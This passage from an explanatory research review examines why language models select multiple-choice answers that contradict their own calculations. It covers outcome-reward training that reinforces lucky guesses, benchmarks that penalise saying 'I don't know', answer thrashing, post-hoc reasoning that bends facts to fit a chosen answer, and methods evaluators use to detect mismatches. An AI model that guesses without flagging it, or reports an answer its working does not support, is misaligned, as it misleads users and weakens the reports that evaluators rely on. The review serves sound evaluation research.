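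| Honest report | 1.562, after the same slip | None: "no option matches" | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward is 0.5, and the standard deviation is also 0.5 because every reward is 0.5 away from the mean. The lucky guess and the sound derivation therefore both get an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, while responses with a reward of 0 get (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1.

The lucky guess and the honest report contain the same working up to the last line. Training raises the probability of that shared text in one response and lowers it in the other. In the simplest form of the update, these changes cancel out, so the slip in the working becomes neither more nor less likely. Only the endings differ, so "the closest is 1.581" becomes more likely and "no option matches" becomes less likely.

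Honestly reporting that the calculated answer matches no option isn't a good answer here, since the right option is on the list and rechecking might have found it. But the same report would also get 0 if the question had no correct option.

The grading program reads only the letter, so flagging a guess does not change the reward. An outcome reward therefore encourages a model to select an option, but does not directly encourage it to hide that the selection is a guess.

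This kind of training also depends on at least one response guessing correctly. If all four responses reported that no option matched, every reward would equal the mean, and the model would learn nothing from the question.

### Why declining never pays under right-or-wrong grading

The same incentive exists outside training. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that developers choose and improve models by their benchmark scores, and that most benchmarks favour guessing over admitting uncertainty.

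Their proof assumes that a right answer scores 1 and that both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0. Any answer with some chance of being right then has an expected score above 0, so declining is never the best choice, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the answers. Even if GPT-5-mini had assigned only a 2 per cent chance to 6 being the labelled answer to the graph question, selecting 6 would have earned 0.02 points on average under this rule.

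Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine is MMLU-Pro, the source of the series question. They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the prompt and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, so that guessing is worthwhile only when the model's confidence is above *t*. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer would lose 3 points.

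A later paper by the same four researchers, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), tests how grading affects the choice between two systems. They gave four frontier models 4,326 short factual questions. In one condition, each model answered twice and declined if it judged the two answers inconsistent. All four models then made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71 to 61 per cent, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the system that made fewer errors. With one point deducted for each error, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 0.43 to 0.52 points per question.

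The researchers themselves raise the main objection to the remedy. Users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a test that states one is less like ordinary use. A model could learn to decline when the prompt lists penalties and still guess on other prompts.

The argument also applies better to a model that is uncertain than to one whose answer matches no option. A model that has correctly summed the series would gain almost nothing, on average, by selecting 1.618. Training would produce that choice only if the model learned to guess on questions where guessing helps and carried the habit over to questions where it doesn't, and the proof can't show whether this happens.

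### When the reasoning and the answer disagree

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, looked for the effect in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images and video. They took a version already trained on written chains of thought and trained it further with GRPO on about 9,200 image and video questions.

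They used two tests. In the first, GPT-4o-mini read each chain of thought and judged whether the final answer was consistent with it. In the second, they kept the chain of thought, shuffled the options and asked the model to answer again. The table gives the percentage of consistent answers, with their own training method, ACRE, in the last column.

| Test and benchmark | Before GRPO | After GRPO | After ACRE |
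|---|---|---|---|
| Answer fits the reasoning, MathVista | 85.2 | 81.3 | 87.5 |
| Answer fits the reasoning, MMVU | 82.3 | 79.7 | 82.8 |
| Same answer after shuffling, MMVU | 31.4 | 49.8 | 74.6 |
| Same answer after shuffling, VideoMME | 12.5 | 25.6 | 29.6 |
| Same answer after shuffling, TempCompass | 5.9 | 10.4 | 17.3 |

In the first test, GRPO increased the disagreement between the working and the selected answer by only 3.9 and 2.6 percentage points. Most of the disagreement was there before GRPO. Human experts who checked 50 responses from each benchmark also found that agreement declined, but only by three responses on MathVista and two on MMVU.

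The second test suggests the opposite, because GRPO made the answers more stable. Huang and colleagues attribute the low starting figures to the model's learned habit of ending its reasoning with phrases such as "thus the answer is (C)". After the shuffle, C is a different option, but the model still copies the letter. The 5.9 per cent on TempCompass fits this explanation, because random picks from four options would agree about 25 per cent of the time. The test is therefore better evidence of copied letters than of unsupported answers.

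Huang and colleagues also sorted the MMVU responses of Video-R1-7B, a related model trained with a variant of GRPO. The reasoning was correct but the answer wrong in 18.4 per cent of responses, and the reverse was true in 2.5 per cent. An outcome reward would wrongly reward only the smaller group. The larger group would get 0, which should discourage those answers, but training evidently hadn't eliminated them. Huang and colleagues suggest that the penalty is itself harmful, because it applies to the whole response and so makes the sound reasoning less likely along with the wrong letter.

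ACRE uses the shuffle during training. It adds a bonus to the ordinary reward, depending on the answers before and after:

- 1 if both are correct
- 0.9 if exactly one is correct
- 0.3 if both give the same wrong option
- 0 in all other cases.

Compared with plain GRPO, this raised average accuracy by 2.2 points on the video benchmarks and 1.5 on the mathematical ones, and took 24 per cent more computing time in a timing test.

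However, ACRE would not stop a model from choosing the nearest option. Shuffling changes the letters, but 1.581 is still the closest number to 1.562, so a model that guessed correctly this way would choose 1.581 both times and receive the full bonus. Even if its guess failed after the shuffle, the model would lose only 0.1.

*CORA* (2026), a later study of models that accept images, also found that after outcome-based training, some reasoning contradicted the final answer. Its method also adds a reward for consistency between the two.

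### Lucky guesses on questions that are too hard

A right answer is more likely to be a lucky guess if the model rarely gets the question right. Schumann and Riezler use this to reduce the reward for guessing. They call a question solvable for a model if the model's true success rate on it is higher than chance.

The true rate is unknown, so they estimate it from a sample. If *k* of *G* responses select the labelled option, and every success rate was equally plausible beforehand, the true rate *μ* follows the distribution Beta(1 + *k*, 1 + *G* − *k*). For a question with *n* options, the probability that it is solvable is

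P(*μ* > 1/*n*).

They multiply each response's advantage by this probability. They also do not divide by the standard deviation, following a variant of GRPO called DrGRPO. The table uses their formulas to show the advantage of a response that selects the labelled option, for a question with five options and 32 responses.

| Responses with the right letter | GRPO | DrGRPO | Probability of being solvable | Adjusted advantage |
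|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.87 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 2.08 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 1.48 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.50 | above 0.99 | 0.50 |

Plain GRPO gives correct answers the largest advantage when they are rarest. Random guessing would get about 6 of the 32 responses right, so 2 right answers are no evidence that the model can do the question. Yet GRPO gives each of those 2 answers almost four times the advantage it would give if half the responses were right. The adjustment removes almost all of that advantage.

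Negative advantages shrink by the same factor, so the adjusted method does very little to discourage the model from reporting that no option matches when a question is too hard for it. The method still discourages such reports on questions the model usually gets right.

Schumann and Riezler trained Llama 3 1B, a small text-only model, on AQuA, a set of algebra problems with five options. A language model then judged the reasoning behind the right answers. The table shows the percentage it accepted.

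| Benchmark | Before training | DrGRPO | Adjusted for solvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 47.0 | 63.7 | 65.0 |
| MATH, as multiple choice | 45.7 | 46.3 | 50.0 |
| GSM8K, as multiple choice | 66.0 | 71.2 | 73.5 |

In the DrGRPO column, a larger share of the right answers had sound reasoning after training, especially on AQuA, even though the reward depended only on the answer letter. This is evidence against the simple view that outcome rewards ruin reasoning.

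On MATH, DrGRPO raised accuracy from 45.1 to 62.5 per cent, but the share of right answers with sound reasoning hardly changed. Multiplying accuracy by the share of right answers with flawed working gives a rough estimate that such answers rose from 24 to 34 per cent of all responses after training. On AQuA, the estimate stayed at about 22 per cent. These estimates count any flaw in the working, so they include much more than nearest-option selection.

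The same probability also improved a reward model, which predicts whether a response is correct. The training target for such a model is normally 1 for every right answer, but Schumann and Riezler replaced the 1 with the probability that the question was solvable, so that likely guesses counted for less. They used the reward model to pick one response from several that all reached the right answer. With Llama 3 8B on AQuA, it picked a response with sound reasoning 92.0 per cent of the time, compared with 90.3 for an ordinary reward model and 81.5 for a random pick.

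### Checking whether the answer follows

Another approach is to score the working directly. *SAIL-RL* (Shu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge, yes or no, whether each chain of thought's logic was sound, whether its facts were right and whether the final answer followed from it.

The third judgement does not depend on whether the reasoning is correct. Under the instructions, working that ends with 1 + 1 = 3 is consistent with the answer 3. The check can therefore distinguish an arithmetic error from a selection that the working doesn't support, which an outcome reward can't do.

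The thinking score is the share of the three checks that a response passes. The total reward is

0.9 × (judging × thinking × answer) + 0.1 × format,

where the answer score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The judging score is 1 if the model correctly decided whether the question needed reasoning at all.

Suppose all four responses to the series question get full marks for judging and format, and the lucky guess passes only the check on facts. The sound derivation then earns 1.0, the lucky guess 0.4, and the other two 0.1 each. The mean is 0.4, so the lucky guess has an advantage of zero and training no longer reinforces it. The honest report is still below the mean, even though its conclusion follows from its working, because the formula multiplies the credit for that by an answer score of 0.

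Shu and colleagues report that when the reward was only for the answer, the model's reasoning and answers became inconsistent late in training. When the reward included the thinking score, they stayed almost perfectly consistent, which is unsurprising because that reward was partly for consistency. Accuracy also rose, by 2.1 points on the MathVision benchmark and 3.2 on WeMath, which is better evidence that the thinking score helped. Multiplying the two scores also worked better than averaging them, which let a right answer make up for poor reasoning.

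They also took the simpler precaution of turning their multiple-choice training questions into free-response ones. Without a list to choose from, the model that made the lucky guess would have answered 1.562 and been wrong. But a model trained this way gets no practice in rejecting a list of bad options.

### How much of this applies to frontier models?

The closest experiment on text-only models used questions without answer options. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers. They then tested the models on unanswerable questions, for example ones missing a necessary fact. In the prompt, they instructed the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer.

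All four models declined less often after training. On one set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30 per cent of the time before training and 8 per cent afterwards.

A published example shows how a model can fill in missing information. In the original problem, someone writes down consecutive whole numbers starting with 1 and erases one, which leaves an average of 35 7/17. The erased number is 7. Shi and colleagues removed the condition that the numbers start with 1, and the trained model assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. The numbers from 27 to 44 without 37 do have that average, but the question does not include how many numbers there were.

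Shi and colleagues then repeated the training but replaced 10 per cent of the data with unanswerable problems, for which they rewarded only "I don't know". Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct now declined 85 per cent of the unanswerable word problems. Two other models went from about 0 to about 80 per cent, while the smallest reached only 4 per cent and needed a larger share of unanswerable problems in its training data. Accuracy on ordinary problems mostly fell by a few points. Some of that loss may come from flawed data, because about 13 per cent of the 300 rewritten problems checked were not properly unanswerable.

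This is good evidence that the reward, and not just a lack of ability, kept the larger models from declining to answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) adds that outcome rewards alone don't ensure that a model's answer depends on its written reasoning, or that a reader could reach the answer from that reasoning. Directly rewarding those two properties improved both without reducing accuracy.

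Experiments therefore provide evidence that outcome rewards can make small models decline to answer less often and can slightly weaken the agreement between their reasoning and their answers. It is an inference that the same training led GPT-5-mini to select 1.618. No one seems to have published a study comparing how a frontier model handles questions with no valid option before and after outcome-based training, and the comparisons of base and tuned models described earlier don't isolate this kind of reward.

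Kim and Jung's results give some reason for caution about inferring that outcome rewards make reasoning models more willing to guess. On questions it had solved, GPT-5-mini made invalid choices less than half as often as GPT-4.1-mini, which is not a reasoning model. If outcome rewards did have that effect, something else about reasoning models more than offset it.

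## Why does a model return to an answer its own working has ruled out?

Training can tie a particular answer to a particular question. If that answer is wrong, the model may later calculate the right one and still report the wrong one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which covers the model's abilities and safety tests, prints an example from a geometry problem. The model had to find the area S of a triangle, and its reasoning had reduced the problem to

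−(1/2)S = −12.

Multiplying both sides by −2 gives S = 24. The model wrote 48, checked the multiplication, got 24 and then announced 48 as its final answer. It went back and forth between the two numbers many times. It wrote "I keep writing 48 by accident" and later "I think a demon has possessed me." In its final response, the model derived S = 24 in one line and gave the area as 48 cm² in the next.

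Anthropic calls this "answer thrashing" and had also seen it while training the previous model, Opus 4.5. It often happened on problems whose answers were labeled incorrectly. Here the right answer was 24, but training had rewarded the model more for 48. Under a reward based only on the final answer, the model would have scored higher if it correctly derived 24 and then answered 48 than if it answered 24.

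An ordinary slip could explain the first 48, but not why the model kept writing 48 after it had calculated 24 and confirmed it.

This wasn't a multiple-choice question, so there was no nearest option for the model to pick. The conflict appears openly in the model's reasoning, but the final response doesn't explain the two numbers. Anthropic saw the behaviour during training, but it saw no distressed reasoning of this kind in ordinary pilot use and doesn't expect it to be common outside training.

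### Where the 48 came from

Anthropic used two methods to look inside the model. The first, an attribution graph, traces a piece of output back to the features that contributed to it. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that researchers can link to a topic or a particular output. The graph for the answer 48 led back to a "say 48" feature that was already active during the problem statement. The model hadn't derived anything yet, so a mistake in its working can't have activated the feature.

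The other method was an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. Anthropic applied it to one token of the problem statement, and its descriptions included the phrase "the standard answer is 48". An oracle's description may be partly a guess, but if the oracle had just solved the problem itself, it would have given 24.

Both results support Anthropic's view that the model had memorised 48. But they come from a single transcript, and Anthropic doesn't describe switching off the "say 48" feature to see whether the model would then answer 24. In many other thrashing transcripts, a feature linked to admitting slips of the tongue or typing errors was active, which fits the model's description of 48 as an accident.

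### How often it happens

Answer thrashing is rare. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports it in around one in 10,000 transcripts. It was about 70 per cent less frequent in that model's training than in Opus 4.6's, which implies a rate of very roughly one in 3,000 for the earlier model.

Anthropic had blamed thrashing on wrong labels, but the later card reports it in other situations too, including on variable names in code. Anthropic now thinks memorising a sequence of text can cause thrashing, whether or not the sequence is an answer.

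In most cases, Mythos Preview recovered and gave the correct response. Occasionally it gave up and returned an empty answer, such as an empty list. An empty answer is closer to abstaining than to choosing a wrong option, but the reader can't tell from it what went wrong.

It's unclear whether thrashing has become rarer since then. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model expressed distress slightly less often in the later stages of training than other recent models, but that figure covers all kinds of distress.

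### A wrong number in the prompt

A model can also pick up a wrong answer from the text it is given. Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025), in *Process or Result?*, took reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 had written while solving problems correctly and changed one or more digits in the results, but left the steps alone. They then gave several reasoning models the same questions with the altered reasoning, introduced as "your previous thought". They counted only questions that the model had already solved without the altered reasoning.

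One question asked for 38,697,082 × 4,133,991. The correct product is 159,973,388,714,262, and the altered reasoning gave a number exactly one million higher. DeepSeek-R1 split the multiplication into parts and added them up. Every running total in the printed output is right until the last line:

159,973,350,017,180 + 38,697,082 = 159,973,389,714,262.

This sum is too high by exactly the million that Cui and colleagues introduced. The printed steps rule out the answer, but a reader would notice only by redoing the last addition. Unlike Opus 4.6's output, DeepSeek-R1's shows no sign of a conflict there.

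Cui and colleagues scored how far each model followed the altered number. If they had changed *D* digits and the model's answer repeated *F* of them, the score was

*D* / (2*D* − *F*).

The table shows average scores on word problems with one altered digit. A model that ignored the changes scored 0.5, and a model that copied them all scored 1.

| Prompt | DeepSeek-R1 | Kimi k1.5 | Doubao | OpenAI o1 | o3-mini |
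|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Told the earlier thinking may be wrong | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Told it is wrong | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Told it is wrong, and the reply is made to begin by saying so | 0.50 | – | – | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Kimi and Doubao copied the altered digit every time, even when told in the prompt that the earlier thinking was wrong. But there were only six word problems, and DeepSeek-R1 returned no final answer on three of them, so small differences in the table mean little. All five models are also old.

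The models that followed the altered number may have checked the earlier work only briefly instead of redoing it. On three of the word problems, DeepSeek-R1 reasoned for 74 to 150 seconds without the altered text and for 14 to 18 seconds with it. o3-mini, which resisted the change, took longer with the altered text than without it. Models also corrected the number more often when more of its digits were wrong. In one case, a model calculated a total that differed from the earlier one by $3,000, reported the difference and kept its own result.

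### An answer that comes before the reasoning

A model may settle on an answer before it writes its chain of thought. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) calls such reasoning post-hoc. The paper tests for it by cutting a chain of thought short after each sentence and prompting the model for an answer. If the answer stops changing well before the end, the remaining steps probably had no effect on it.

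In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem without editing any reasoning. They used 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions with opposite answers, such as whether Buffalo has a larger area than Lota in Chile and whether Lota has a larger area than Buffalo. Each model answered every question ten times, reasoning step by step.

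They counted a pair as a case of after-the-fact justification if it met all of these conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- On questions of that type, the model leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 points.
- The model did worse on the question whose right answer went against that lean.

The table shows the share of pairs that met them, in per cent.

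| Model | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54 |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (base model) | 3.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 64,000 tokens of thinking | 0.25 |
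| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 tokens of thinking | 0.04 |

Earlier versions of the paper gave higher rates, from 3.2 to 19.6 per cent, because they included more ambiguous questions. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2 per cent of the remaining pairs are ambiguous. That is higher than the rate in nine of the sixteen rows, so ambiguity could explain some of the smallest figures.

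A model can change a fact in its reasoning to fit an answer. When asked whether the film *Taal* came out later than *Puratchikkaaran*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking answered yes 25 times out of 25. When asked the reverse, it answered yes 23 times out of 25. It always dated *Taal* to 1999 but dated *Puratchikkaaran* earlier or later to suit the answer. With extended thinking off, it said it had no information about when *Puratchikkaaran* was released.

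Each response here supports its own answer, so a reader can see the contradiction only by comparing the responses to the two questions.

Arcuschin and colleagues let five of the models answer "N/A" when neither yes nor no was clearly right, but this made less difference than one might expect. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate fell from 7.42 to 4.76 per cent, but GPT-4o-mini's fell only from 13.49 to 12.81, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose slightly. More thinking didn't always help either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined some questions for lack of information when it had the smaller thinking budget, but invented reasons to answer them when it had the larger one.

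### Did the answer really come first?

Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't proved that the model's answer shaped its reasoning. Swapping the two names in a question may change which facts the model recalls, and those facts may then determine its answer. This could explain many of the cases in which the stated facts changed. But it can't explain the cases, a median of 18 per cent of the flagged pairs, in which the model kept its facts consistent and changed its argument.

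They also tried to predict Llama 3.3 70B's lean towards yes or no from its internal activity before it began to reason. The best prediction accounted for about two thirds of the variation between types of question. This shows that the model's lean was partly present in advance, but it doesn't show that each answer was.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*. They tested five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on questions with two options, and predicted each model's final answer from its internal activity just before the chain of thought. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their predictions scored at least 0.98 on two of the four tasks, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where written reasoning generally helped the models most.

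They then altered the internal activity to push the model towards the other answer. This often changed the final answer, and more often than an equally strong push in an unrelated direction did. When the new answer was wrong, the model's reasoning usually contained either an invented false premise, such as "Lionel Messi is a basketball player", or a conclusion that didn't follow from its true premises.

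The second form resembles a model that calculates 1.58198 and selects 1.618. But the results on logical deduction suggest that an answer is less likely to be fixed in advance when the model has to work it out, as it does with the series. The push also seldom changed the answer in the one reasoning model that Cox and colleagues tested.

### What to expect when no option matches

An earlier answer can therefore come from training, from the prompt or from a preference that exists before the reasoning starts. On the series question without 1.581, these three sources should lead the model to select different options. The table gives predictions because no one seems to have run this comparison.

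| Source of the earlier answer | What the model should do | What should change its behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| It memorised 1.581 in training | Write 1.581 although it isn't listed, or choose whichever option now has the old letter | Changing the numbers in the question |
| The prompt contains a draft that gives 2.000 | Choose 2.000, although 1.618 is closer | Deleting the draft or changing its answer |
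| It preferred 2.000 before reasoning | Choose 2.000, with working that bends towards it or doesn't lead to it | Rewording the question, but not correcting the working |

The same tests would help with an output that starts with a guess of 2.000, derives 1.58198 and ends with 2.000. Researchers could delete the guess and let the model continue. The model should then choose another answer if the guess caused the final selection, but should still tend to choose 2.000 if the guess only reflected an existing preference.

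GPT-5-mini could have chosen 1.618 just because it was the closest option, which would involve none of the three sources. A prior preference for 1.618 would have produced the same choice, so the output can't rule that out. Memory of the labelled answer is a poor explanation for both outputs that Kim and Jung print, because it would have favoured 1.581 on the series question and 3 on the graph question, and they had deleted both answers from the options.

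Memorised answers are a greater concern when the dataset's label is wrong and the wrong answer is still among the options. Suppose the dataset had listed 1.618 as the answer to the series and a model had trained on it. The model might then calculate 1.58198 but select 1.618 even with 1.581 available, whereas a search for the nearest option would select 1.581.

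## How can evaluators detect a mismatch that the score hides?

Evaluators can find a mismatch by reading a model's full output and comparing its calculated answer with the options. They don't need the label for this, so the check works even when the answer key is wrong. It has five steps:

1. Find the computed value, meaning the last result that answers the question as written.
2. Convert it to the units and form of the options.
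3. Compare it with every option, using a tolerance chosen before reading the output.
4. Compare it with the final selection.
5. Record whether the output flags a mismatch, and where.

In an invented example, a question asks for the average speed of a cyclist who rides 7.5 km in 22 minutes. The options, in metres per second, are A 5.28, B 5.48, C 5.86 and D 6.14. The model writes:

> Twenty-two minutes is 0.3667 hours, so the speed is 7.5 / 0.3667 = 20.45 km/h. This corresponds to option C. The answer is C.

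| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Computed value | 20.45 km/h |
| In the options' units | 20.45 / 3.6 = 5.68 m/s |
| Options within 0.01 m/s | None (the nearest, 5.86, is 0.18 away) |
| Final selection | C, 5.86 m/s |
| Mismatch flagged | No |

The evaluator would record that the model chose the nearest option without flagging the mismatch. The phrase "corresponds to" makes this worse by implying that two different speeds are equal.

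Skipping the conversion would make 20.45 look wrong against any list in metres per second, even one that included 5.68. A loose tolerance would produce false matches. At 5 per cent, both 5.48 and 5.86 would be accepted.

An evaluator can't tell from the record alone why the mismatch happened. Here the model calculated correctly, and 5.86 looks like 5.68 with two digits swapped, so the question probably contains a typing error. But an arithmetic mistake by the model could have produced the same record, so the evaluator has to solve the question independently to tell which error occurred.

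The first step is difficult because a model may calculate more than one result. In the graph question, GPT-5-mini derived 3, found that it wasn't listed and then switched to a problem whose answer is 6. A program that took the last number would find 6 on the list and report no mismatch. It would also miss the mismatches in Song and colleagues' study where models recalculated until they reached a listed number. It's safer to record every complete result in order and note whether the value changed after the model considered the options.

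The grading program that Raman and colleagues used recognizes equivalent forms by subtracting one formula from another and checking whether the difference simplifies to zero, so it treats 1 + 1/(e − 1) and e/(e − 1) as the same answer. For numbers, it rounds the reference answer to as many decimal places as the model gives. This rounding works poorly for comparing a value with a list of options. On the series question, 1.58198 would fail to match 1.581, while an answer of 1.6 would match both 1.581 and 1.618. The tolerance should depend on the options rather than on how many digits the model writes.

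### Using a second model as the judge

Reading thousands of outputs by hand is impractical, so some researchers use another language model to check them. In *AutoRubric*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a judge for models that solve problems that include images, many of them mathematical. The judge reads the reasoning and the final answer but not the label. It then returns the value the reasoning reached, the answer the model gave, and whether the two agree. If the answer is a letter, the judge compares the value with the text of that option.

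In one of their examples, which is a real mismatch, a model solved 2z − 15 = 7, got z = 11 and wrote that this "does not match any of the choices". It then wrote that it would recheck, incorrectly stated that z = 12 satisfied the equation (substituting 12 gives 9, not 7) and selected C, which was 12. The judge correctly reported that the reasoning had reached 11 and that the selection was inconsistent with it.

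The model flagged this mismatch and then withdrew the flag, so in the fifth step evaluators check where the flag appears. A user who saw only the final answer would miss a warning in the middle of the reasoning.

Jia and colleagues checked 100 of the judge's verdicts by hand, 20 from each of five benchmarks. The judge flagged over 85 per cent of the inconsistent outputs (its recall), and over 90 per cent of the outputs it flagged were inconsistent (its precision). They don't report how many of the 100 were inconsistent, so it's hard to tell how exact these figures are.

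The precision would also fall on a dataset where inconsistency is rare. If 20 of the 100 outputs were inconsistent, and the judge found 18 of them and wrongly flagged one of the other 80, its precision would be 18/19, or 95 per cent. With the same error rates on 10,000 outputs, of which only 100 were inconsistent, it would find 90 of those but raise about 124 false alarms. Its precision would then be only 42 per cent, and someone would still have to read the flagged outputs.

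Jia and colleagues used the judge to calculate a "strict accuracy", which counts an answer only if it is right and agrees with the reasoning. The table shows averages over the five benchmarks, in per cent, for six of the eleven models they compared.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AutoRubric | 55.26 | 53.24 |
| VL-Rethinker | 54.15 | 49.22 |
| Vision-G1 | 53.92 | 48.37 |
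| NoisyRollout | 52.39 | 50.66 |
| Perception-R1 | 51.24 | 50.09 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 49.04 | 45.24 |

Vision-G1 fell from third place to sixth, while NoisyRollout rose from fifth to second. A benchmark that scores only the answer would therefore be misleading about which models reliably give answers that match their reasoning.

Jia and colleagues trained their own model, AutoRubric, from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with an added reward for reaching key steps in the reasoning. Under the judge's strict accuracy measure, a version rewarded only for right answers lost 6.7 points, compared with 3.8 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B itself. This increase of about 3 points is similar in size to the fall in agreement that Huang and colleagues measured after outcome-based training.

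Strict accuracy can't reveal an invalid forced choice, though. GPT-5-mini's 1.618 was already wrong, so it scores zero with or without the judge. To find such cases, evaluators must also check the judge's verdicts on wrong answers.

Evaluators may also need to change the judge's instructions. Jia and colleagues told the judge to allow "reasonable approximations" when it compares numbers, so a judge might accept 1.618 as a match for 1.58198. It is safer to have the judge extract the computed value and an ordinary program compare it with the options.

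### Six kinds of inconsistency

*Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (Santano, 2026) presents a more general judge for safety evaluations and distinguishes consistency from faithfulness. Reasoning is consistent if the written text leads to the answer, which anyone can check in a saved transcript. It is faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer, which researchers can test only by intervening, for example by adding a hint.

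The judge checks for six kinds of inconsistency in this order and reports the first one it finds.

| Kind | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Absent reasoning | The text doesn't engage with the question |
| Contradictory reasoning | It argues in incompatible directions |
| Apparent confusion | It is incoherent and reaches no conclusion |
| Reasoning reversal | It concludes one thing and the answer is another |
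| Reasoning abandonment | The answer ignores specific points it raised |
| Perfunctory reasoning | It is too thin to have produced the answer |

To test the judge, Santano labelled 60 transcripts, many of which she had altered to make them inconsistent. Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the three models she tried, with a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.71, but it missed all five examples of contradictory reasoning. DeepSeek V4 Flash had a recall of only 0.39, so the choice of judge matters a lot.

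She then applied the judge to outputs from Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and gpt-oss-120b. On open-ended moral questions, it found about 1 per cent of Gemini's and DeepSeek's outputs inconsistent and 10 per cent of gpt-oss-120b's. On three sets of multiple-choice questions about the models themselves, the rates ranged from 2 to 26 per cent. Santano suggests that asking for a single letter encourages models to treat reasoning as a formality.

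Most of the flagged outputs had perfunctory reasoning or none, so those rates don't measure how often answers contradict the working. One of DeepSeek's outputs was just "(B) No". The 26 per cent came from Gemini, and Google's interface had supplied only a summary of that model's reasoning, so the full reasoning may have been more thorough.

Reversals were less common, though they come closest to a selection that the working doesn't support. In one, Gemini was asked which stage of a model's development a piece of text came from. The summary of its reasoning ended by favouring evaluation, but Gemini selected pretraining. The summary may have left out a later switch to pretraining.

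Santano counts a short answer as consistent if it follows from the conclusion of the reasoning. GPT-5-mini's answer to the series question would probably pass this test, because the model concludes in its reasoning that 1.618 is the closest choice and then selects 1.618. The switch from 1.58198 to 1.618 happens within the reasoning, before the conclusion. Unless a judge compares the computed value with the selected option, as Jia and colleagues' judge does, it will miss most cases in which the model selects the nearest option and explains its choice.

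### When the grader misreads the answer

An apparent contradiction can also come from the program that extracts the final selection. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, tried five extraction rules on five open reasoning models. On a single MMLU output from Qwen3-32B, the rules gave these results:

- A search for exact phrases such as "The answer is" found nothing.
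- A broader version of that search took an answer from the middle of the model's thinking.
- A search for the format requested in the prompt returned the text of an option, not its letter.
- A search for the last letter in brackets found the right answer.
- A search for the last single capital letter returned the C from a unit of measurement.

The choice of rule changed which model came first. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model beat the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions under the strictest phrase search, but the 14-billion version came first under the broader search. On MMLU-Pro, switching to the broader search raised Qwen3-32B's score from 15.3 to 68.4 per cent.

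Such errors can create an inconsistency that isn't in the model's response. If the working leads to option D but the program mistakes the C in a unit for the final answer, the fourth step will report a contradiction. Kim and Jung's results also depended on how strictly their program read the final line.

Answer extraction can also hide a good response. If a model writes, "The closest is (C), but none of the options is correct," a search for the last letter in brackets would record C and miscount a clear rejection as an invalid forced choice.

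Jo and colleagues propose Answer Regeneration. They give the model the question and its full output again, add "Answer:" and take the letter it rates most probable. On MMLU, this raised accuracy by 1.2 to 5.0 points over the best extraction rule for each model. In a sample of 300 outputs on which the two approaches disagreed, regeneration matched a human reading far more often.

Regenerating the answer by choosing the most probable letter is a poor way to detect mismatches, because it always produces a letter, even if the model had written that every option was wrong. Jo and colleagues acknowledge that the regenerated answer can differ from the one the model stated. They also found that much smaller models could regenerate answers almost as well. When a model with 1 billion parameters read Qwen3-32B's outputs, accuracy was 86.9 per cent, compared with 87.1 per cent when Qwen3-32B read its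 own. That is reassuring when the output contains an answer, but when it doesn't, the small model is making the selection itself.

As a safeguard that takes little effort, evaluators can run two different answer-extraction rules and read the outputs on which the rules disagree. They should also keep the full text and the exact passage each rule picked out, so that others can check the selection.

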